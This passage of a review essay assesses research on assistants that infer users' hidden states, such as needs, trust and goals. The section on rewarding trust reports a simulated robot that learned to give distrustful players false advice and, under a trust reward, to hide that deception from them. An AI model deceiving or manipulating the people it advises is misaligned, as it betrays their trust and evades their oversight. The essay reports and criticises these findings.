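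Chattopadhayay and Halder's theoretical guarantee holds only if the model has no access to the raw record when it makes a decision. That condition is awkward for an assistant, which has to answer what people say. A designer could have the model choose its next move from the probabilities alone, and give it the conversation only when it writes the reply.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also assume that the observation and transition models are known. Neither of their two test problems, a standard puzzle about a hidden tiger and a simulated attack on a computer network, has a human user. With a human user, something would have to turn each message into one of a fixed set of observations. The obvious tool is another language model, but the observation model would then have to account for that model's mistakes.

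### What the scoring formula leaves out

Suppose the user's message has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ. For each candidate need uᵢ, Xu and colleagues calculate

ℓᵢ = (1/n) Σ log p(xₖ | conversation so far, uᵢ), summed over the n tokens,

where the conversation so far includes the earlier tokens of the message. They turn these scores into a belief with

P(uᵢ) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ), summed over the candidate needs.

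The probability of the whole message is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is exp(nℓᵢ). Bayes' rule would therefore give

P(uᵢ) ∝ previous P(uᵢ) × exp(nℓᵢ).

The published formula omits the previous belief and the factor n, so it uses a likelihood only in approximation.

Both omissions make the belief respond less to evidence. In an invented example, a message of 20 tokens has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token under one need and −2.2 under another. The message is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under the first need, and Bayes' rule would raise the probability of that need from 50% to 98%. A message of 5 tokens with the same averages would raise it to 73%. The published formula gives 55% for both messages, regardless of their length.

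Evidence doesn't accumulate properly either. If three messages each favoured one need by two to one, the correct odds would be eight to one, or 89%, but a belief that starts afresh with each message would stay at 67%. The earlier messages remain in the context and can change how the model scores the new one, but this doesn't replace multiplying by the previous belief.

Weakening the evidence somewhat makes sense because many differences in token probability reflect how the model imagines a certain kind of user would phrase things, and multiplying twenty of them could make the assistant far too confident. Dividing by the message's length prevents this, but a designer could instead keep the previous belief and choose a fixed discount by checking it against data.

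The candidate needs are another source of error. The same model writes and scores them, so a need it never writes gets no probability. Xu and colleagues add a new candidate when it explains the message better than the existing ones or when the belief stays too uncertain. A candidate may fit a message well because the model wrote it after reading that message. On average, a candidate lasted only 1.89 turns before another replaced it, although benchmarks of this kind usually give the simulated user a fairly stable goal. Some of this turnover may be useful rewording, but it leaves little time to gather evidence about any one candidate.

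### Predicting a counselling client's next state

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Their main data set, CAMI, labels each turn with one of three stages: not yet considering change, considering it, or preparing for it. PUMA identified the stage correctly in 68.9% of 427 turns, compared with 66.7% for a language model that read the conversation in one long prompt. The difference is about nine turns and could easily be due to chance.

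PUMA predicted the stage at the next turn with an accuracy of 0.717. Accuracy rose from 0.613 in turns 0 to 2 to 0.757 after turn 10, which Luo and colleagues attribute to accumulating evidence. A Bayes filter would also improve as evidence accumulated, but later turns may simply be easier to predict. If most clients have settled into one stage by then, a rule that always predicted that stage would improve too. PUMA also predicted the next stage more accurately than it identified the current one, which is odd because a forecast is normally less certain than an estimate of the present. Comparing PUMA with a rule that always predicts the most common stage at each point in the session would help show whether the improvement comes from accumulating evidence.

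A second test used 133 transcripts of real counselling sessions, in which experts had labelled clients' remarks as favouring change, resisting it or neutral. Over 2,382 turns, PUMA predicted the current label correctly 63.9% of the time and the next one 53.2% of the time. The better of two long-prompt versions scored 60.2% and 43.0%. The ten-point gain on the next label is more convincing than anything in the first test. But the labels describe what a client expresses, and a client may talk about change mainly to please the counsellor. PUMA therefore showed some ability to anticipate what real people would say next, which is a weaker result than inferring how ready they were to change.

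All these figures score only the label PUMA chose, not the uncertainty it reported, so they cannot show whether its confidence rose and fell by the right amount.

### Outdated memories

An assistant that remembers people for months also has to notice when an earlier estimate no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. A transition model would lower the probability of cycling after the injury and raise it again as the leg heals. Many assistants instead store remarks separately and retrieve the ones that most resemble the current request. A request for a commuting plan will retrieve the remark about cycling, but perhaps not the one about the leg.

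Chao and colleagues built 400 cases in which a new remark undermines an old one without openly contradicting it. A language model generated the cases, and experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then buried each pair of remarks in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens and tested three abilities:

- recognising that the old fact no longer holds, when a question asks about it directly;
- rejecting a request that assumes the old fact, such as one for a maintenance plan for a bike ridden every day;
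- using the new fact in an ordinary request that mentions neither remark.

The best model tested got 55.2% of the 1,200 questions right. Models often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may do better.

In some cases the answer key seems more certain than the evidence. One user says they have got used to life in Portland, and later mentions a bark scorpion that dry heat had driven indoors and into their boot. Chao and colleagues treat this as invalidating the belief that the user lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. Suppose there was a 95% chance that the user still lived there, and that people who have moved away are ten times as likely to send such a message (invented figures). The probability that the user still lives in Portland would then be

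0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) ≈ 0.66.

The best response might be to ask where they are.

### Learning from a teacher that knows the state

In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model to respond as though it knew the user's state, without requiring it to write that state down. They simulate users with a language model that keeps a record of each user's goals, mood, concerns and trust, and uses it to write the user's messages. An assistant called the Oracle sees the same record and writes the replies. A smaller model then learns to imitate the Oracle from the conversation alone.

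Wang and colleagues show that a model that imitated the Oracle perfectly would give each reply as often as the Oracle does after the same conversation. Suppose that, after a certain conversation, 70% of the simulated users want reassurance and 30% want facts (invented figures), and the Oracle gives each what they want. The trained model would reassure 70% of the time and give facts the other 30%. Those rates would match what users want overall, but a short question might serve the user better. The Oracle already knows what each user wants and has little reason to ask, so a model that copies it may not learn to ask either.

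After training on 8,244 examples with simulated mental states, Qwen2.5-7B followed preferences from earlier in a conversation 56.8% of the time, up from 23.4%. On BigToM, which tests whether a model can work out what a story character believes from what the character has seen, Qwen's score for beliefs rose from 31.0% to 44.0%, and a Llama model gained even more. An OLMo model lost 8.2 points, although it too became better at following preferences. This training therefore does not reliably improve reasoning about beliefs.

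Answering questions about a user also turned out to be a different skill from using the answers. The researchers trained versions of Llama on question-and-answer examples, dialogues, or both, then tested them on preferences that users had only implied.

| Training | Picks the right answer from a list | Writes a reply that suits the user |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| Questions and answers only | 38.6% | 31.7% |
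| Dialogues only | 24.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 37.5% | 45.6% |

A designer who tested only whether the model could state a user's preferences would have chosen the version that wrote the worst replies.

### Finding out what someone wants

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), the hidden state is the task the user wants done. A language model plays the user. It is given the full task, such as buying a particular toy excavator, but its first message may say only that it wants to keep a child busy. The assistant can talk with the user for up to 15 turns before it commits to a task. After each turn, the researchers have the assistant rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread, so the list doesn't influence the conversation. A random guess would be right 6.7% of the time.

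Across 14 models, the average success rate from the vaguest starting requests was 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. The researchers ran the models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so they might do better with more reasoning. The GPT-5.4 models usually committed within one to three turns and gained very little information from the conversation.

A model's growing certainty was a poor sign that it was right. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, greatly reduced its uncertainty in the shopping conversations but chose the right product only 15% of the time. In 53% of conversations, it was wrong and more confident than the median for all conversations. Reinforcement learning cut that share to 19% and raised accuracy to 24%. When the trained model was wrong, it was usually highly uncertain, which would at least give the assistant a reason to keep asking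 questions.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, using five products and somewhat more specific opening requests. The participants found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for a typical one. With standard errors of 7 and 6 points, their lead over the best model could be chance, but their lead over a typical model is more convincing.

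The models' median success rate rose to 49.5% when they read the human assistants' conversations instead of their own. They could interpret good evidence about as well as people could, but had failed to draw it out with their own questions. An evaluation that gives every model the same transcript would miss this weakness in asking questions.

### What counts as the true state?

Each of these studies needs a true state to compare the model's estimate with. In most of them, that state is text written by or for a language model.

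| Study | Who writes the user's messages | What counts as the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A language model | A goal written in its prompt |
| Chao and colleagues | A language model, with expert editing | The scenario's answer key |
| Wang and colleagues, training data | A language model | The record from which it writes |
| Luo and colleagues, real transcripts | Counselling clients | Experts' labels for their remarks |
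| Dai and colleagues, main tests | A language model | The task in its prompt |
| Dai and colleagues, human users | People | A task they had already completed |

When a language model plays the user, it writes its messages from a description of the user's state. An assistant that recovers the description has shown that it can infer another model's instructions from that model's messages. Scoring candidate needs would work especially well if the same model played the user under the same instructions, because the observation model would then be exactly right, as it was in the T-maze simulations. Real users do not write from such a description, and their state may not have a settled one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated states are "not measurements of a real user's mental state".

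Human judges do not remove the problem if they treat the prompt as the truth. Xu and colleagues had three people read the description behind each simulated user and choose which of two inferred profiles matched it better. Depending on the model, the system gave the higher probability to the judges' choice 65.3% to 85.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is evidence that the system's probabilities track the prompt. Similarly, the annotators who approved 98% of the training conversations that Wang and colleagues sampled were judging coherence and relevance, and had no real user's state to check.

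Simulated users can also follow rules that people don't. Luo and colleagues built a simulated counselling client whose readiness to change is a number that rises when the counsellor's words resemble sentences in the client's profile. The client starts to consider change once the counsellor has touched on 30% of those sentences. A counsellor could therefore make progress by covering the right topics, even if a real client would have felt pushed. Luo and colleagues use the simulator to compare counselling methods and say the results are not direct evidence of clinical effectiveness.

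Results can depend heavily on which model simulates the user. When Xu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with a Claude model in that role, their system's average emotional-support score fell from 73.0 to 55.9. The system still outscored the other methods, but its lead over the next best shrank from 2.8 points to 1.5.

Dai and colleagues made the most direct comparison with human users by replacing the simulated shopper with real people for three of the assistant models. The assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time with people, after about 13 turns, and 42.0% of the time with the simulator, after about 12. This gives some support for using the simulator to represent users who know what they want, though averages can match even if individual people behave quite differently from the simulator, and these participants were describing tasks they had already completed. Dai and colleagues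 note that they could not reproduce vague, unformed goals in people, so their lowest scores, which come from the vaguest requests, have not been checked against human users. The simulator also does not capture people who change their minds, get frustrated with the assistant or withhold something private.

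## Does tracking hidden states improve assistance?

Accurately inferring a person's hidden state is valuable only if it leads to better help, and the comparisons so far have not established whether it does. The trust-POMDP trials and the working-memory study lacked strong baselines, and the memory-hint simulation did not measure how much its hints helped. A convincing test has to compare an assistant that tracks the hidden state with a sensible one that doesn't.

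### When the best advice does harm

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example in which ignoring the user's habits makes things worse. The user can go left for a guaranteed 0.5 points, or right to a second choice, where left loses 1 point and right wins 1. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the first choice, but would pick at random if they reached the second.

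The best plan is to go right twice, for 1 point. Suppose the assistant always suggests this, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their expected score is

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × (α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0) = (1 − α)/2 + α².

A user who accepts 80% of suggestions gets 0.74, but one who accepts 25% gets 0.44, which is less than they would get alone. The second user sometimes follows the assistant into the risky position and then ignores the advice they need there. If α, the probability that the user accepts a suggestion, is below one half, the assistant should suggest going left.

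The assistant gains more from estimating α when mistakes lose more points. Suppose half of all users accept 20% of suggestions and the other half accept 90% (invented figures). Suggesting right to everyone averages 0.65 points, and tailoring the suggestion to each user averages 0.68. If the wrong second turn lost 3 points instead of 1, the averages would be 0.53 and 0.64. The assistant must also take some risk to learn α. When it suggests left and the user goes left, it learns nothing about acceptance, because this user would have gone left anyway.

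Dieckow and Murena tested the idea only on simulated users, who crossed a grid towards a target while landmarks attracted or repelled them. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, an assistant that estimated their acceptance and habits clearly beat one that always suggested the best action. It did as well as an assistant that knew the users' true parameters. Greatly overestimating acceptance harmed assistance the most.

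### Tests with people

In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), each person worked with a real robot to fill a shopping list that only the person could see. The person could not pick up a corrosive cleaning product, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Each had six turns per round and the lists had eight or nine items, so neither could finish alone.

Their model, the TICC-POMDP, tracks the list, the person's capabilities and the person's belief about the robot's capabilities. It represents each capability by counts of successes and failures. With a starting count of one each, three successes and one failure would give a 4/6 chance of success next time. The T stands for trust, but the researchers measured trust by questionnaire and did not include it as a hidden state.

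Estimating a person's capability can prevent mistakes about their goal. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to the list including the cleaning product, and a capable person who needed it would take it within three turns 80% of the time (invented numbers). If the person doesn't take it in that time, a robot that treats them as capable lowers the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 17%. A robot that accounts for their inability to pick it up stays at 50% and may fetch it for them.

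The baseline robot also inferred the list but had no model of capability. Lee and colleagues analysed 24 of the 28 participants. Over the last three of five rounds, teams with the TICC-POMDP robot scored significantly higher than teams with the baseline (p = 0.002). The published test statistic implies a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is large. People also reported more trust in the TICC-POMDP robot (p = 0.04), but this was one of four survey questions, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

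This is good evidence that the whole system helped, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring the person's capabilities. The TICC-POMDP robot also earned a bonus for correcting people's beliefs about what it could do, for instance by hovering over the sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up. The four excluded participants had said in the last round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up a bottle, even though they couldn't pick it up at all themselves. That answer could depend on which robot they had worked with, so excluding them may have biased the comparison.

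*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an assistant should change its advice when a person's trust is very low or very high. Participants answered 30 questions each. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

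The adaptive assistant added reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used real people and a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled, with 30 people per condition for science questions and 20 doctors per condition for diagnoses. In a further test, a language model gave the advice to 30 people in each of two conditions:

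| When the person's trust was low or high, and they first disagreed with the AI | Same advice throughout | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected correct advice, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

In the experiments with the simulated AI, always giving supporting reasons was less effective and made the doctors' decisions worse. The timing of an explanation therefore seems to matter as well as its content. However, the comparison at low and high trust has a weakness, because an explanation can change a person's later trust and so change who remains in the low-trust group. Some of the difference in the table may reflect who was in each group.

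People in this study reported their trust after every question, so the assistant didn't infer it. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried five ways of estimating trust from the record. The best estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51. None scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, the score a method would get if half its detections were correct and it caught half the real cases. Four of the five methods used how accurate the AI or the user had been, and one of these also used the AI's confidence. All four ignored whether the user had accepted the advice, so a Bayes filter might do better. Still, the study shows the benefit of knowing people's trust, and asking them about it may be easier than inferring it.

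Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, estimated trust without asking people to report it. A simulated robot collected objects from shelves while a person supervised. For each object, the robot could try by itself or ask the person to steer. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, asking for help earned 1, and being interrupted by the supervisor earned nothing. The robot succeeded with 75% of the complex objects.

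Eighteen people each worked with two robots to test a model that had been fitted to 33 other people. The first robot asked for help with complex objects unless the probability of high trust exceeded 0.73. The second never asked for help, regardless of trust. Median scores were 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second (p = 0.0007), and people also reported higher trust in the first.

The choice of baseline probably exaggerates the value of tracking trust. The researchers estimated that a robot ignoring trust would average 1.02 points by attempting a complex object and exactly 1 by asking. Always asking would therefore have been almost as reasonable a fixed rule. Testing it would have shown whether the gain came from asking at all or from choosing when to ask.

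The robot's method of estimating trust also differs from a full Bayes filter. The update, as printed, counts an interruption as a bad experience that may lower trust, but it has no separate step that treats the interruption as evidence that trust was already low.

### Helping without inferring goals

All these assistants depend on a model of the person, and a wrong model can do harm. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that assistants should not infer goals at all. People may not know their goals, may change them, or may pursue them poorly, and even a slight error in the inferred reward can lead an assistant to harm the person it serves. The paper proposes that the assistant instead increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning their influence over what happens next.

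The measure is the mutual information between the person's current action and future states, which is how much the action reveals about the future. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors, which lead to different rooms. Their choice determines the room, so it carries 1 bit of information. If an obstacle forces them into the same room whichever door they choose, their choice carries no information. An assistant that removes the obstacle gives the person a real choice without having to guess which room they want.

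The paper proves that more empowerment raises a lower bound on the person's average reward over a long enough period. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that they can eventually reach every state. The bound is an average over possible goals, so it may not hold for someone with one particular goal. The method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but these results cannot show whether people would prefer this kind of help.

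The choice between the two approaches depends on how well the assistant can identify the goal. Suppose it can clear the way to two rooms, so that the person reaches the object they want in 6 steps, or fetch the object it thinks they want. Fetching leaves the person 1 step if the guess is right and 16 if it is wrong (all invented). Fetching is better only if the guess is right more than two-thirds of the time:

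1 × p + 16 × (1 − p) < 6 when p > 2/3.

An assistant that is right 90% of the time should fetch, which takes the person 2.5 steps on average. But if it is 90% confident and right only 60% of the time, fetching takes the person 7 steps on average, and clearing the way would have been better. Increasing people's options should therefore work best early on, when their goals are unclear or the observation model is untested. Tracking goals should work best for routine tasks with a few familiar goals, where the assistant can check its accuracy.

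Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Most people would want a feature that catches missed clicks, even though it gives their actions less influence over the outcome by stopping slips from affecting it.

Another option is to train a policy that goes directly from the record of behaviour to the assistant's next move. The best move depends on the history, but POMDPs do not require the assistant to summarise that history using labels such as "trust". A neural network could learn its own summary and avoid having to choose between trust and low self-confidence when both call for the same help. Wang and colleagues' results give this idea some support. The language model they trained only on dialogues wrote much more suitable replies, although it was hardly better at identifying users' preferences.

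Direct training should be most useful when designers have many records of similar interactions and a reliable measure of success. A model with explicit states needs less data if its structure is roughly right, and designers can reuse it when the available kinds of help change. They can also inspect a mistaken assumption about a person, which is difficult if the assumption is spread across a network's weights. Direct training doesn't prevent manipulation, since a policy can learn to exploit distrust without being told to.

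### Rewarding trust

*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) reports such a policy in a simulated card game. An opponent lays cards face down and states what they are, and the player decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. The cards stay hidden unless the player makes an accusation. A robot that knows the truth advises the player.

The player in the simulation tends to do the opposite of the advice when trust is low. A robot rewarded only for the team's results learned to use reverse psychology, giving a distrustful player false advice so that the player would make the right decision. When the opponent was cheating, the robot advised the player not to accuse them. The player accused them anyway, and the revealed cards showed that the advice was wrong, which lowered trust further. When the opponent was honest, the robot advised the player to accuse them. The player didn't, so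 the cards stayed face down and nobody discovered the deception.

Yu and colleagues proposed adding trust to the robot's reward when trust is low. They also tried rewarding trust all the time. The last two columns count the times that reverse psychology succeeded:

| The robot's reward | Correct decisions, overall | Correct decisions, low trust | False advice revealed | False advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
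| None (random advice) | 61% | 53% | – | – |
| Team results | 74% | 73% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team results and trust | 68% | 54% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team results, and trust when it is low | 63% | 42% | 192 | 1,468 |

The proposed remedy cut total successful deception by more than half but more than tripled the deception that the player could not detect. This is better described as a robot learning to avoid getting caught, though Yu and colleagues regard it as a good balance between trust and team performance. At low trust, the robot's advice also led to worse decisions than random advice did.

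These results come only from simulated players, and reverse psychology works in this game because the researchers programmed the players to respond to it. It would not work on someone who merely ignored a distrusted robot. Yu and colleagues describe earlier work by Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) that compared both kinds of player and also found that robots may learn manipulative behaviour. An incorrect observation model could therefore lead an assistant to deceive people even when deception doesn't help.

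A simple remedy is to forbid the robot from giving advice that is false according to its own information. Another is to reward accurate trust instead of high trust, as Lee and colleagues' bonus does. Their robot compares its true chance of success with its estimate of the chance the person expects, then adds the smaller of the two probabilities of success to the smaller of the two probabilities of failure. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the person expects 50%, the bonus is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. If the person expects 95%, it is 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. If they expect 80%, it is 1, the maximum, so the robot gains nothing by making itself look better than it is. But the robot calculates this bonus from its own estimate of the person's belief, so a poor estimate would still reward the wrong behaviour.

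The robot in Mangalindan and colleagues' study is a milder case. It asks for help when its supervisor's trust is low, although it is equally likely to succeed with a complex object at any level of trust. A supervisor could easily take the request as a sign that this object is unusually difficult. The researchers describe the policy as building trust, but the immediate scores are enough to explain it. Supervisors let the robot try 94% of the time at high trust and 43% at low trust, and an uninterrupted attempt earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Asking earns 1 point, so an attempt has the higher expected score once the probability of high trust passes about 0.73, which is the threshold the robot used.

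### Changing what people see

An assistant can also make people's beliefs more accurate by showing them distorted information. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) tested this with 12 people on four tasks. Its assistant learns how a person misreads information, then alters the display to compensate. In a spacecraft-landing game, people tended to land at an unsafe angle, apparently because they underestimated the tilt. When the assistant exaggerated the tilt on an indicator, by a different amount for each person, people kept the craft significantly more level.

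Performance improved on all four tasks, including a driving game in which the assistant replaced delayed video with a prediction of the current view. Reddy and colleagues could not measure whether people's beliefs had become more accurate, but they could for simulated users finding their way around a house. With the assistant, these users had more accurate beliefs about their location and reached their goal in every attempt, compared with 73% of attempts without it.

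The assistant does not need to know the person's current goal, so people can still decide what to do. But the method assumes that they keep interpreting the display the same way once the help begins. Suppose a pilot reads every tilt on the indicator as half its true size, so the assistant shows 20° when the craft tilts by 10°. If the pilot learns to read the indicator correctly, they will believe the tilt is 20° and overcorrect. Reddy and colleagues refit their model after each attempt and report that people's adaptation tended to improve performance. The pilot may still be badly prepared for a craft with an ordinary indicator.

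### What repeated help leaves behind

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose a framework for the lasting effects of AI assistance. It separates a person's performance during assistance from the state they carry into the next task. That state can include skill, judgement, reliance, self-monitoring, bias and a sense of control, and these may change in different directions. They define an assistant's effect as the difference between the person's state after using it and their state after a realistic alternative, such as practice with a textbook or a different assistant.

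The comparison matters because people also change without AI. In an invented example, students who used an AI tutor score 80 immediately afterwards and students who used a textbook score 70. Two months later, the scores are 75 and 72. The tutor's advantage has shrunk from 10 points to 3, but 2 of the 7 lost points are due to the textbook group improving. A drop in performance when the tool is taken away also doesn't prove that people have lost skill, because they may only be lacking the tool's help.

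Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply the framework to four existing studies. In a classroom experiment, an AI tutor greatly improved students' results during practice, but the researchers detected no corresponding gain on a later exam taken without it. In another study, 86 medical students trained with or without a simulated AI that was accurate on most cases but consistently wrong on one type. Those who trained with the AI repeated its error when they later worked alone, although they were slightly more accurate on some other cases. An assistant that tracked only their trust or overall accuracy would have missed the bias it taught them.

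### When help makes the model out of date

An observation model fitted before an assistant starts helping can become wrong because the help changes how people behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant assumes people accept 80% of suggestions when their trust is high and 30% when it is low. It then gives people with high trust reasons to doubt its suggestions, and they become more careful and accept only 50%. Under the old rates, this looks like low trust, so the assistant starts giving them reasons to accept its advice, which is the wrong help because their trust is still high.

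Including the assistant's moves in the observation model avoids this mistake only if the data used to fit it cover those moves. Mangalindan and colleagues collected suitable data by having the robot randomly ask for help with 10% of simple objects and 33% of complex ones. Under their final policy, the robot asked in a predictable pattern, and people might respond differently once they noticed it.

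The assistant's actions can also affect the evidence it gets. If it infers that someone can't do a task and always takes over, it will never see them succeed, and they may lose the skill through lack of practice. The assistant's estimate could then become true because the assistant acted on it.

Designers can look for these problems by checking whether the model still predicts people's actions. In the example above, a steady acceptance rate of 50% matches neither of the assumed rates. The mismatch shows that something has changed, which could be people's trust, their ability to spot bad advice or their response to explanations. To find out which, the assistant needs evidence that doesn't depend on how it currently helps. It could ask people directly or, with their consent, occasionally leave out the explanation at random and compare their choices with and without it.
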